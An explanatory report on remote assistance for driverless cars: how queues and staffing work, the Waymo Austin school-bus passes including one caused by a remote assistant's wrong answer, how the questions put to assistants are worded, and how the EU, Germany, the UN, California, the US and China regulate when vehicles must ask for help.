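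Rare requests may also be harder. If better software handles all the simple cases, the assistant sees only scenes the software could not resolve, after a long quiet spell and with little recent practice. Sending extra false requests to keep people alert would be a poor solution, because each one delays a car and most would teach the assistant to press "approve". Recorded exercises would give the same practice without stopping cars in traffic.

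### Shortening the queue without moving the threshold

A company whose assistants are falling behind can change the order in which they answer requests. Suppose that 10% of requests in the invented fleet are urgent, for example because the car is blocking a junction, and that assistants always take these first. With 3 minutes of driving between requests, an assistant becomes free about once a second, so an urgent request waits about a second instead of 7.4 minutes, while the others wait 8.3 minutes. The total waiting in this example stays the same, but more of it falls on cars that do less harm by standing still.

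It is hard to tell which requests are urgent. A car can report that it is standing in a junction or that vehicles have stopped behind it, but it may not detect that one of them is an ambulance, particularly if it asked for help because it could not interpret the scene. One participant in the ROADS study wanted the main screen to switch automatically to the most urgent case after a short warning. Participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, so some automatic ordering seems necessary. But switching the screen while someone is drawing a path could cause the confusion between cars that makes parallel requests risky.

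A company could instead answer the shortest requests first. If a 10-second confirmation and a 90-second change of route arrive together and one assistant is free, taking the confirmation first makes the other car wait 10 seconds, while the reverse order would make the car needing confirmation wait 90. Answering short requests first therefore lowers the average wait. It also tends to put false requests first, because they are usually quick to answer, and leaves the cars with real problems until last. A sensible rule would limit how long shorter requests can delay a longer one.

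Grouping similar requests saves time because assistants spend much of each request understanding the scene. If ten cars at the same junction ask for help and ten assistants spend 30 seconds on one car each, the total is five minutes of work. If one assistant spends 30 seconds on the first car and 10 on each of the others, the total is two minutes, though the last car waits longer than it would if ten assistants were free. Grouping is therefore useful when there is already a queue. The assistant must still look at each car's picture again, since a gap in traffic open to the first car may have closed by the time the fourth reaches it.

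Sharing one answer among many cars saves far more time. In the fallen-tree example, 40 cars might arrive before a crew clears the road. Answering them separately at a minute each would take 40 minutes. If the first assistant marks the road as blocked, the system can send the other 39 another way, and someone only has to check occasionally whether the tree is still there. Waymo's blackout mark works on the same principle. Sharing suits facts that stay true for a while and apply to every car, such as a closed road or a dead signal. Permission to use the oncoming lane applies to one car for a few seconds, so a company should never share it.

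When cars share an answer, a mistake also affects all of them. If an assistant wrongly marks an open road as blocked, 40 cars make a detour, and if they wrongly mark a flooded road as clear, 40 cars may drive into the water. The company could use a little of the time it saves to ask a second assistant. Daw and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining several people's answers to the same task improved accuracy. If each assistant is wrong in 0.5% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 case in 40,000. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake.

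Finally, centres can share staff. Hampshire and colleagues estimate that San Francisco needs 40 assistants and neighbouring San Jose 23, or 63 in total, while Houston, which has about as much traffic as the two together, needs only 54. Combining the San Francisco and San Jose centres would therefore save nine assistants, or let the same 63 handle a larger surge in requests. The saving would be greater for cities that are far apart, because their rush hours come at different times and the same storm or power cut is unlikely to hit both. But assistants would have to answer questions about streets and local traffic rules they don't know well, which could lengthen the handling time and reduce the saving.

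## School buses in Austin: when the car did not ask, and when the answer was wrong

In staffing models, a request counts as finished once a remote assistant answers it, whether or not the answer is right. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses in the city since the start of the school year. There is no public evidence that the cars requested help in those other cases.

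Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its signals on. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

### At least 25 passes in seven months

The Austin school district learned from its stop-arm camera recordings that Waymo cars were passing its buses. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district checked the recordings only after the news media showed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The same news prompted a federal investigation in October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

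The cameras filmed Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. KXAN, a local television station, had counted 22 passes by late December and could see children in seven of the videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one more on 25 March 2026. That makes at least 25 in just over seven months.

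A stop-arm camera records what a car did but not whether it had requested remote assistance. Only the pass on 12 January has a publicly documented request, so remote assistance played a part in at least one of the 25 passes and possibly in more. Waymo could determine the number from its logs.

Human drivers pass school buses too. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August by the time KXAN published the first 19 videos, so Waymo's share was below 0.3%. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that none of the cars had hit anyone and that he was confident they did better than human drivers. He may be right, but the citations alone can't show it, because the comparison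 also depends on how often Waymo's cars and other drivers met a stopped bus.

### Why the cars moved off again

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

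Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The district had filmed 19 passes by then, so at least seven had another cause or Waymo had not traced them. In KXAN's videos, some cars did not stop at all, which may be a different error. Riggs, an outside expert who examined the Austin cases, warned in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* against treating them as identical, and thought Waymo was not entirely at fault in every one.

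The recall report does not mention remote assistance. If the cars did not request help, these were missed requests, probably of a kind that a confidence threshold can't catch because the software was confident in its mistake. The software wrongly predicted what the bus would do, and nothing in Waymo's description suggests that it was unsure of the prediction.

A list of situations would have worked better. In one of the patent applications described earlier, the car asks for help whenever a school bus is nearby, and an assistant who saw the stop arm would presumably have told the car to stay. The extra work would be small. Peña says Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 5,000 and each question takes 30 seconds, assistants would spend about 42 hours a week answering, out of the 11,760 hours that 70 assistants on duty around the clock provide.

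But if the assistants were wrong 0.5% of the time and the cars always followed their answers, those 5,000 questions would produce 25 wrong answers a week. Austin's cameras had filmed 1.5 passes a week at the height of the problem. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the whole country and some wrong answers would only keep a car waiting. Still, asking about every bus could replace software errors with a larger number of human errors.

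In these cases the car also did not need a person's help. It had already detected the bus and begun to yield, so a fixed rule to stay still would have been enough. Waymo's fix is close to such a rule, since the car now prioritizes staying still for a school bus with active signals over clearing the way.

### Whether the fix worked

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. In a letter on 20 November, the Austin school district complained that five passes had happened after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The cars involved in those five passes may not yet have had the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused.

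The passes in December, January and March happened after the update was complete. They were less frequent, at roughly one every two weeks up to mid-January, although that period included the winter holidays. Waymo called this a "material improvement".

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public. If NHTSA counted all 19 of the early Austin passes, it must know of at least 20 later ones, but the published Austin counts include only about six. Either many of the later incidents happened in other cities, or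 NHTSA left out some of the early ones. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine passes between May 2025 and January 2026.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone filming the car, and the period included the summer holidays.

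### The question and the answer on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. At about 7:55 am, in clear, dry weather, a westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

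1. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, using the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

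Nobody was hurt. The NTSB does not say how long the answer took or what made the car ask. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the car asked because other cars were passing. This is plausible, because when other drivers keep going there is normally no reason to stop, but the NTSB does not say whether all three cars had passed by the time the Waymo car asked.

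The request can't be classed as false or justified, because nobody outside Waymo knows what the car would have done without it. The car might have waited until the bus left, or it might have set off without asking, as other cars had in the autumn. It was correctly waiting when it asked, but after it got the answer it set off when it should have kept waiting.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither problem looks likely to explain the wrong answer. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. The car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown the signals.

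### What "No" can mean

The wrong answer may also have come from the question's wording, which combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. An assistant could answer "No" because the vehicle is some other kind of bus, because the signals are off, or because they can't see any signals, though the last reason doesn't justify driving on. The NTSB does not specify whether the assistant could also have chosen an answer such as "can't tell".

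The table compares the car's question with three invented alternatives.

| Question | What "No" could mean | What the car could do after "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a school bus with active signals? | Another kind of bus, signals off, or signals out of sight | Unclear, since only the first two are reasons to go |
| Are the stop arms out? | The arms are folded in, or something hides them | Ask about the lights and the view |
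| Can you see the whole side of the bus facing the car? | Something blocks the view | Wait and ask again |
| Has the bus turned off its signals and folded in its stop arms? | At least one signal is still active, or the assistant can't be sure | Stay stopped |

With the last wording, the car stays where it is if a hurried assistant is unsure and presses "No", whereas the same answer to the original question releases it. A developer can't count on hurried assistants to press "No", because people who have answered "Yes" all morning may do so again without looking. The developer can at least choose, through the wording, which hasty answer is dangerous.

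Three short questions take longer than one, which matters when other cars are in the queue. At a school bus the delay does little harm, since the car should be stopped anyway while the bus's signals are on.

The assistant's view of the scene matters as much as the wording of the question. The three cars that passed the bus drove between it and the Waymo car, so they could have briefly hidden a stop arm. A strobing light is dark between flashes, so someone who glances at a still picture may see it unlit. Waymo's assistants can rewind the video, which would help with both problems if they took the time. These explanations of one answer are speculative because nobody has published what the assistant saw, but an engineer could test each with recorded scenes.

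Sometimes a person can't see any more than the software can. In the Atlanta case, Waymo told Reuters, according to The Autopian, that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from the angle its car approached. An assistant would have looked through the same car's cameras. They might still have guessed that the bus was loading from children standing at the kerb, but only if the question led them to look for children. Asking "Is anyone getting on or off?" might have been more useful than asking about signals.

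### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo had told Markey that its automated driving system "can also reject" an assistant's suggestions, and his office asked why the car complied anyway. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has publicly explained why it did.

One likely reason is that, as with the harmless object described earlier, a car has little basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not resolve itself. The assistant gave information about the signals, and the ADS then made the decision to drive on. The way ahead was apparently clear, so a collision check would have passed.

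A clear path is also poor evidence that passing a school bus is safe. Waymo pointed out in its recall report that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past buses. Those sensors would help if a child were already visible, but the law makes drivers wait because a child may run out from behind the bus too late for anyone to brake.

After the March pass, Waymo said it cares deeply about road safety and would keep working with the school district and the NTSB. The statement did not mention the assistant's answer. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account on 3 March. It later added the 25 March pass to the investigation, and it intends to issue safety recommendations. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean it ends in early 2027.

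### How much one answer should count

Asking prevents mistakes only when q, the cost rule's chance of a wrong action after asking, is lower than the chance that the car's own plan is wrong. A car that has stopped for a school bus is a special case, because its current plan, to stay stopped, is almost harmless. If the bus's signals are off, the car wastes some time by waiting.

Suppose cars stop 1,000 times for buses whose signals they can't read with confidence. The signals are active in 800 cases and off in 200, and assistants are wrong 0.5% of the time. These figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the two assistants make mistakes independently.

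| Rule | Questions | Illegal passes | Needless waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay until the bus leaves | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Act on one assistant's answer | 1,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Go only if two assistants agree that the signals are off | 1,203 | 0.02 | 2 |

Asking one person avoids 199 needless waits and causes four illegal passes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the waits are. A car that never asks could block the lane for an hour behind a bus that has broken down with its signals off. At an ordinary stop, the car would lose about a minute, and avoiding that delay hardly justifies any risk to a child.

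Under the single-answer rule, 203 cars are told that the signals are off, and four of those answers, or about 2%, are wrong. That is nearly three times the 0.7% threshold for asking for help in the earlier example. So an answer that contradicts what the car has seen should usually lead to a second question before the car moves. Only the 203 cars that would otherwise drive off need to ask again, so the second check adds about a fifth to the workload.

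If a passing van hid the stop arm from the first assistant, though, a second assistant looking at the same picture won't see it either. Waiting five seconds and sending the first assistant a new picture would then help more.

If a single "No" is enough to release the car, asking repeatedly makes a wrong release more likely. A no-progress timer could trigger repeated questions during a long stop. One of the January passes involved a bus on a special-needs route, where loading a wheelchair might take several minutes. The NTSB does not say whether that car asked for help. But if a car asked every 30 seconds during a five-minute stop and each answer had a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong "No" would be nearly 5%. The software should therefore keep the earlier answers and weigh them together.

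In its recall query, NHTSA will investigate why Waymo's cars passed school buses after the update. Waymo says the update changed how the car weighs staying still against clearing the way, and made other improvements around school buses, which it did not specify. Even if the update works perfectly, a car might still pass a bus when an assistant wrongly tells it that the signals are off.

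## What regulators require of the trigger

Texas law required Waymo's cars to stop for the school bus in Austin, but it let Waymo decide whether they should also ask a person about it. Most regulation of driverless vehicles also leaves the trigger to the developer. Lawmakers could specify when a vehicle must ask, how early it must ask, how fast a person must answer, how many vehicles one person may serve, or what the company must report. None of the rules in the table covers all five.

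| Place | Status at the end of 2026 | What the rules fix |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | Developers must describe their triggers, log every request and report some of them each year |
| Germany | Act in force since 2021, ordinance amended in May 2026 | A vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop and propose a manoeuvre |
| United Nations | Adopted in June 2026, probably in force from 2027 | Conditions for approving an ADS, with most remote roles undefined |
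| California | Emergency provisions in force since 1 July 2026 | Companies have 30 seconds to answer a first responder's call |
| United States, federal | A warning in July 2026, with bills pending | Companies must report certain crashes, but not requests |
| China | Trial guidelines issued in December 2023 | At least one remote person for every three driverless taxis |

### The European Union: developers describe their own triggers

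In the European Union, a public authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for the ADS of a driverless vehicle. It calls the remote assistant a "remote intervention operator", and the manufacturer's application must state what triggers a request to this operator. A fuller set of documents must list the types of situation in which the ADS requests support, how it sends the request and what happens if the request fails.

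The regulation prescribes only a few triggers. If the manufacturer's safety plan includes a remote assistant, the vehicle must alert that person when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain or detects a major failure, and passengers must have a way to call. The manufacturer chooses the confidence scores and waiting times. Since the documents only have to list types of situation, a manufacturer could probably write "blocked lane" without stating whether the car waits 8 seconds or 120.

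An approval authority can still test whether the car does what its documents say. If they state that the car asks for help behind a parked van and pulls over when nobody answers, the authority can park a van on a test track and watch. It can then repeat the test with nobody at the remote desk, because the regulation lists the operator's absence among the scenarios to check. It can also inspect the manufacturer's confidential hazard analysis, which must cover mistakes and misunderstandings by remote staff. For example, an inspector could ask what the car does if a remote operator wrongly answers "No" to a question about a school bus.

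Missed requests are much harder to find this way. If a car fails to ask for help in 1 of every 1,000 scenes, a test of 50 scenes has about a 5% chance of including one. A test with one car also can't reproduce hundreds of cars at dark traffic signals. The tests must confirm that the vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by blocking a lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres, but the regulation gives no number for "too many".

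The definition of the remote assistant's tasks includes confirming a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes "while the vehicle is at standstill". A car that wants approval for its path around some cones may therefore have to stop first, even if it detected them from 200 metres away. Stopping reduces the risk that the assistant answers from an outdated picture, but it lengthens the delay from each request. Under the cost rule, that raises the threshold for asking, so a developer might let the car decide alone in some scenes where it would have asked if it could do so while moving.

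After a crash, the regulation also requires the ADS to aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. The ADS may resume normal operation only after a check that the vehicle is safe, but the check can be done by the ADS, a person or both, so no person has to be involved. This rule would probably not have kept the Cruise car still in October 2023, because its software had already assessed the collision incorrectly. The car's attempt to pull over could even count as the manoeuvre that the regulation requires.

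The rules on data are stronger. The vehicle must log every request it sends and every input from the remote assistant, with the reason, the position, the software version and the time to within a second. An investigator could use these entries to work out how long the car waited for each answer, and whether the request rate fell suddenly after an update. The log also records collisions and emergency manoeuvres, so the investigator could look for any that happened without a request beforehand. That would find some missed requests, but not a case where the car drove past a school bus without a collision or emergency manoeuvre, because the log would not record the event.

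The log may also be too small for a car that often requests help. The European Commission recommends room for 2,500 time stamps, which it expects to last six months. That is about 14 a day, or 7 requests if each request and each answer needs its own stamp. At the rate of Cruise's cars, two to four requests per vehicle-hour, a car operating 16 hours a day would fill the log in three to six weeks. New entries would then replace the oldest ones, which would be lost unless the company kept a copy elsewhere.

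Manufacturers must also report certain events to the approval authority every year, as rates per hour of operation or per kilometre. These events include requests that follow a failure of the ADS and remote interactions related to major failures. The list does not clearly cover requests from a car that is working normally, such as a question about cones. The authority passes the reports to other authorities and to the Commission, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

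The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the provisions on requests. It mainly concerns cars that park themselves. One new rule resembles the cancellation settings described earlier. If a parking car only appears to have left its operational design domain, for example because its positioning was briefly inaccurate, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. This prevents a needless stop, and possibly a false request.

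The amendment also lifts a sales limit for self-parking cars. For other driverless vehicles, the special approval scheme still allows only 1,500 registrations of each type per year across the Union. This limit slows the growth of fleets that could all ask for help at once, although remote assistance was not the reason for it. Neither regulation specifies how quickly an assistant must answer or how many vehicles one assistant may handle, and member states can still regulate how driverless vehicles operate on their roads.

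### Germany: a trigger in the statute

Germany has gone further than the European rules and written a trigger into its Road Traffic Act. The government's 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. The vehicles may operate only in areas that the competent state authority has approved (Library of Congress, 2021). Each needs a "technical supervisor", which the Act defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres (Bundesministerium der Justiz).

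The trigger is in section 1e. When a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must do the following:

1. It brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor.
3. It sends the data that the supervisor needs to judge them.

Under section 1f, the supervisor approves a manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. A supervisor who can't see whether a bus has its stop arm out would therefore have a legal reason to withhold approval. The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle has to check it and refuse it if it would endanger people.

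In the earlier example of a delivery van in the lane, the German trigger would require the car to stop and ask for help if passing meant crossing a solid centre line that the law forbids it to cross. If the line were broken, the car could pass on its own, even though the oncoming traffic would be just as dangerous. The trigger is easy to test because it follows from the traffic rules, but it works only when the car recognises the rule it is about to break.

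The German minimal risk condition is stricter than the one in J3016, which allows a vehicle to stop in its path. The January 2026 edition by Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg (2026), a state inspection authority, requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. A car behind a van should therefore try to find a safer place to wait than the live lane.

The Act also covers cases in which the vehicle can't manage the driving task for some other reason. The supervisor may then specify a manoeuvre, and the vehicle must ask for one with sufficient time in reserve. The Act does not define this time in seconds. In the laboratory study by Nick and colleagues, people took an average of 28 seconds to answer even the simplest type of request, and a car at 50 km/h covers almost 400 metres in that time. Any wait for a free supervisor adds to the delay. A vehicle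 that gives enough warning when a supervisor is free may therefore give too little when all of them are busy, even though its trigger has not changed. An authority that tests one car with one supervisor ready at the desk will not detect this problem.

Industry most wants to change the requirement that the technical supervisor be a natural person. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes that a company should also be able to serve as technical supervisor, with clearly assigned roles for its staff. This would suit large remote centres, where each request goes to whoever is free. But a named person is easier to hold responsible than an organisation when an approval turns out to be wrong. A company could also use the change to assign more vehicles to each member of staff, since the Act itself sets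 no limit on vehicles per supervisor.

The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, and the federal motor transport authority can demand this data. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) sets out the details of approval and operation, including the supervisor's qualifications. Parliament last amended this ordinance through an Act of 12 May 2026.

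### A United Nations regulation without definitions

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to the database GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after member countries receive notice, so this one was probably not yet in force at the end of 2026.

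The regulation leaves remote assistance rather vague. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a proposal for a second version, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". The proposal calls for separate definitions of remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention, and a statement of which parts of remote support the regulation covers.

Because of this gap, one authority might treat a confirmation request as remote assistance and ask to see its trigger, while another might treat it as an ordinary function of the vehicle and not examine the trigger. Countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals, so both approvals would be valid abroad. Without shared definitions, regulators also couldn't compare request rates between companies, which was May Mobility's objection to publishing the rates.

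### The United States: rules for emergencies

California's first rules to set a time limit for answering apply to calls that people make to the company. Companies have 30 seconds to respond to a call from a first responder, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The department finished its last round of revisions to the text on 5 February 2026 (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*), and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

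The limit addresses a real failure, since one city caller spent 53 minutes on hold during the San Francisco power cut. But it covers only how long callers wait. The car may still wait in the queue for a remote assistant, and a firefighter who gets through in 30 seconds still needs somebody who can move the vehicle. A company could even meet the limit by making its cars wait longer. In the earlier staffing example, moving one of 12 assistants to the telephones would lengthen the cars' average wait from 27 seconds to 82.

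The new rules also let emergency officials send a manufacturer an electronic message that marks an area (geofencing). California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) requires the manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department revised this wording to match Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law.

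Geofencing could prevent many requests, since a car that stays away from a fire won't need help with the hoses in the road. But the message has to arrive early. A car already waiting for permission to cross a dark junction can't follow an order to leave until it gets that permission or finds another way out. A late order could also cause a new burst of requests from cars that have to turn round in unfamiliar ways.

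California's Public Utilities Commission counts stoppages, and the motor vehicle department's new rules add reports on immobilised vehicles. These reports measure one result of a bad trigger or a slow answer, but the rules don't specify when the car has to ask for help.

There is even less federal law on requests for help. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority approves a trigger before the vehicle goes on the road, although NHTSA can seek a recall afterwards. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes. In July 2026 it warned developers about vehicles that block first responders, but the warning did not set a waiting time or a number of staff. As Senator Markey has described them, his pending AV Safety Data Act and the further bill he has promised would regulate what companies disclose, but not the triggers.

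### China: counting people instead of requests

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety staff if the city government agrees. The operator must have at least one such person for every three vehicles. At that ratio, the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty at any time instead of about 70. Covering every hour of the week would take around 4,200 employees.

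Staffing at one person to three cars would have helped in San Francisco. In the earlier example of 800 cars, of which 80 needed an answer at the same moment, 267 people would have been available. On an ordinary day most of them would have little to do. If each car asked for help once every two hours, each person would get only three requests in that time, with the problems of boredom and lost practice described earlier.

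A fixed ratio also changes a developer's incentives when it sets triggers. A company that can cut staff as requests fall saves wages when its cars ask for help less often. Under the Chinese rule, it must employ the same number of people either way, so it may as well let the cars ask whenever they are uncertain. This removes one reason to set triggers that request help too rarely, but it also removes part of the reward for better software, since a car that rarely needs help costs as much to supervise as one that often does.

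A limit on waiting time would address the actual problem more directly. A regulator could require, for example, that a person answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds. A company could comply by hiring people, improving its software or, as Zoox says it can, keeping some cars off the road. But it could also make the cars request help less often, so a rule on answering times has the same weakness as a duty to report requests.

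### Should the law name the situations?

A trigger fixed by law has some advantages. An inspector can test it in an afternoon, it applies equally to every company, and it works even when the software is wrong but reports high confidence. If the law had required a car to ask a person for help whenever it stopped for a school bus, at least some of Waymo's cars in Austin would have asked before they started moving again.

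A trigger required by law can cause problems later, when the software or the fleet has changed. Suppose better software would illegally pass only one school bus a week without help. The law would still require it to ask a person about all 5,000 buses in the earlier example, and the 25 wrong answers could do more harm than the software's own mistake.

Waymo's power-cut problem shows how quickly this can happen. A law requiring a person to approve every crossing at a dark signal would have suited the company's small early fleet. By December 2025 it would have stopped hundreds of cars, and it would have banned the later remedy, the blackout mark.

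Rules about outcomes avoid this because they leave the design to the company. California's police can now cite a company when its car commits a moving violation, whether or not the car asked for help. Such a rule covers confident mistakes that no trigger catches, but it applies only after the car has done something wrong and somebody has noticed. In Austin, cameras had filmed 19 illegal passes before Waymo's recall, and in the Cruise crash the first sign of the fault was a woman's injury.

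The size of the penalty matters too. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he sees some merit in the view that keeping score is enough. A rough calculation supports him on fines. Suppose a violation costs $300 and the police notice 1 in 100, so each violation costs the company $3 on average. Half a minute of an assistant's time, at $30 an hour, costs 25 cents. A company that weighed only these two costs would have its cars ask for help only when the chance of a violation was above 8%, more than ten times the 0.7% threshold in the earlier example. Recalls, lost permits and bad publicity cost far more than fines, and are probably why outcome rules work at all.

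The case for a fixed trigger is stronger where a mistake could be terrible, waiting does little harm and there is reason to doubt the software's judgement. A car that has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian on a city street meets all three conditions. A law could require it to stay still until a person has looked at its camera feeds. Better software would make such cases rarer, but the check would still be useful. For a parked van or an odd row of cones, the European approach seems more sensible. The developer chooses and describes the trigger, and the authority can test whether the car behaves as described. The description would be more useful if it had to include the threshold values.

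### How a duty to report could make cars ask less

Koopman worries that counting requests creates pressure to minimise them, and the cost rule can represent that pressure. In the first example, the harm of a wrong action was 1,000, the cost of asking was 2 and the threshold was 0.7%. Suppose a company must publish its request rate and counts the bad publicity as a further cost of 8 per request. Its cost of asking rises to 10, and its threshold rises to 0.005 + 10/1,000, or 1.5%.

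Suppose a scene has a 1% chance of a wrong plan, and the total cost to everyone is 10 if the car carries on and 7 if it asks. The car should ask. But asking now costs the company 15, so the car carries on. In 1,000 such scenes, it will make about 10 mistakes instead of 5, while the published figures will show 1,000 fewer requests.

A company could also reduce the count of requests without changing how much help its cars get. It could combine three questions in one request, or have staff watch the cars and step in before a car requests help. It could also leave out requests that the car withdraws before anyone opens them. The European rules call for yearly figures on requests after failures, and those figures depend heavily on what a manufacturer classes as a failure.

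A duty to report stoppages has the opposite effect. The table uses the ten delivery vans from the earlier example, where a person always answers 20 seconds after the request. A stop is reportable after 120 seconds, which is the California commission's threshold.

| Waiting time before the request | Requests | Reportable stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 9 | 0 |
| 25 seconds | 6 | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 3 | 3 |

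A company that reports only requests looks best with the longest waiting time, which holds up traffic the most. If it reports only stoppages, it has no reason to choose 25 seconds over 8. If it reports both, the 25-second setting looks best, which is a reasonable choice in this example. But the company could still cheat by letting its cars cross the centre line without asking anyone, which produces neither a request nor a stoppage.

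To close that gap, a regulator needs to measure missed requests. It could have independent reviewers check randomly chosen recordings of awkward scenes in which the car did not ask for help. The reviewers would have an advantage over the car because the recordings also show what happened next. If the car should have asked in 1 of every 1,000 of these scenes, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missed request, and reviewing it at 30 seconds per scene would take 25 hours. A sample ten times as large would include about 30 missed requests, enough to estimate the rate roughly.

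The regulator would have to draw the sample itself, because a company could otherwise define "awkward" to exclude its worst scenes. The regulator could also draw a new sample after each software update. If requests fall by half and the share of missed requests stays the same, the car has probably improved. If that share rises, the company has more likely relaxed a threshold.
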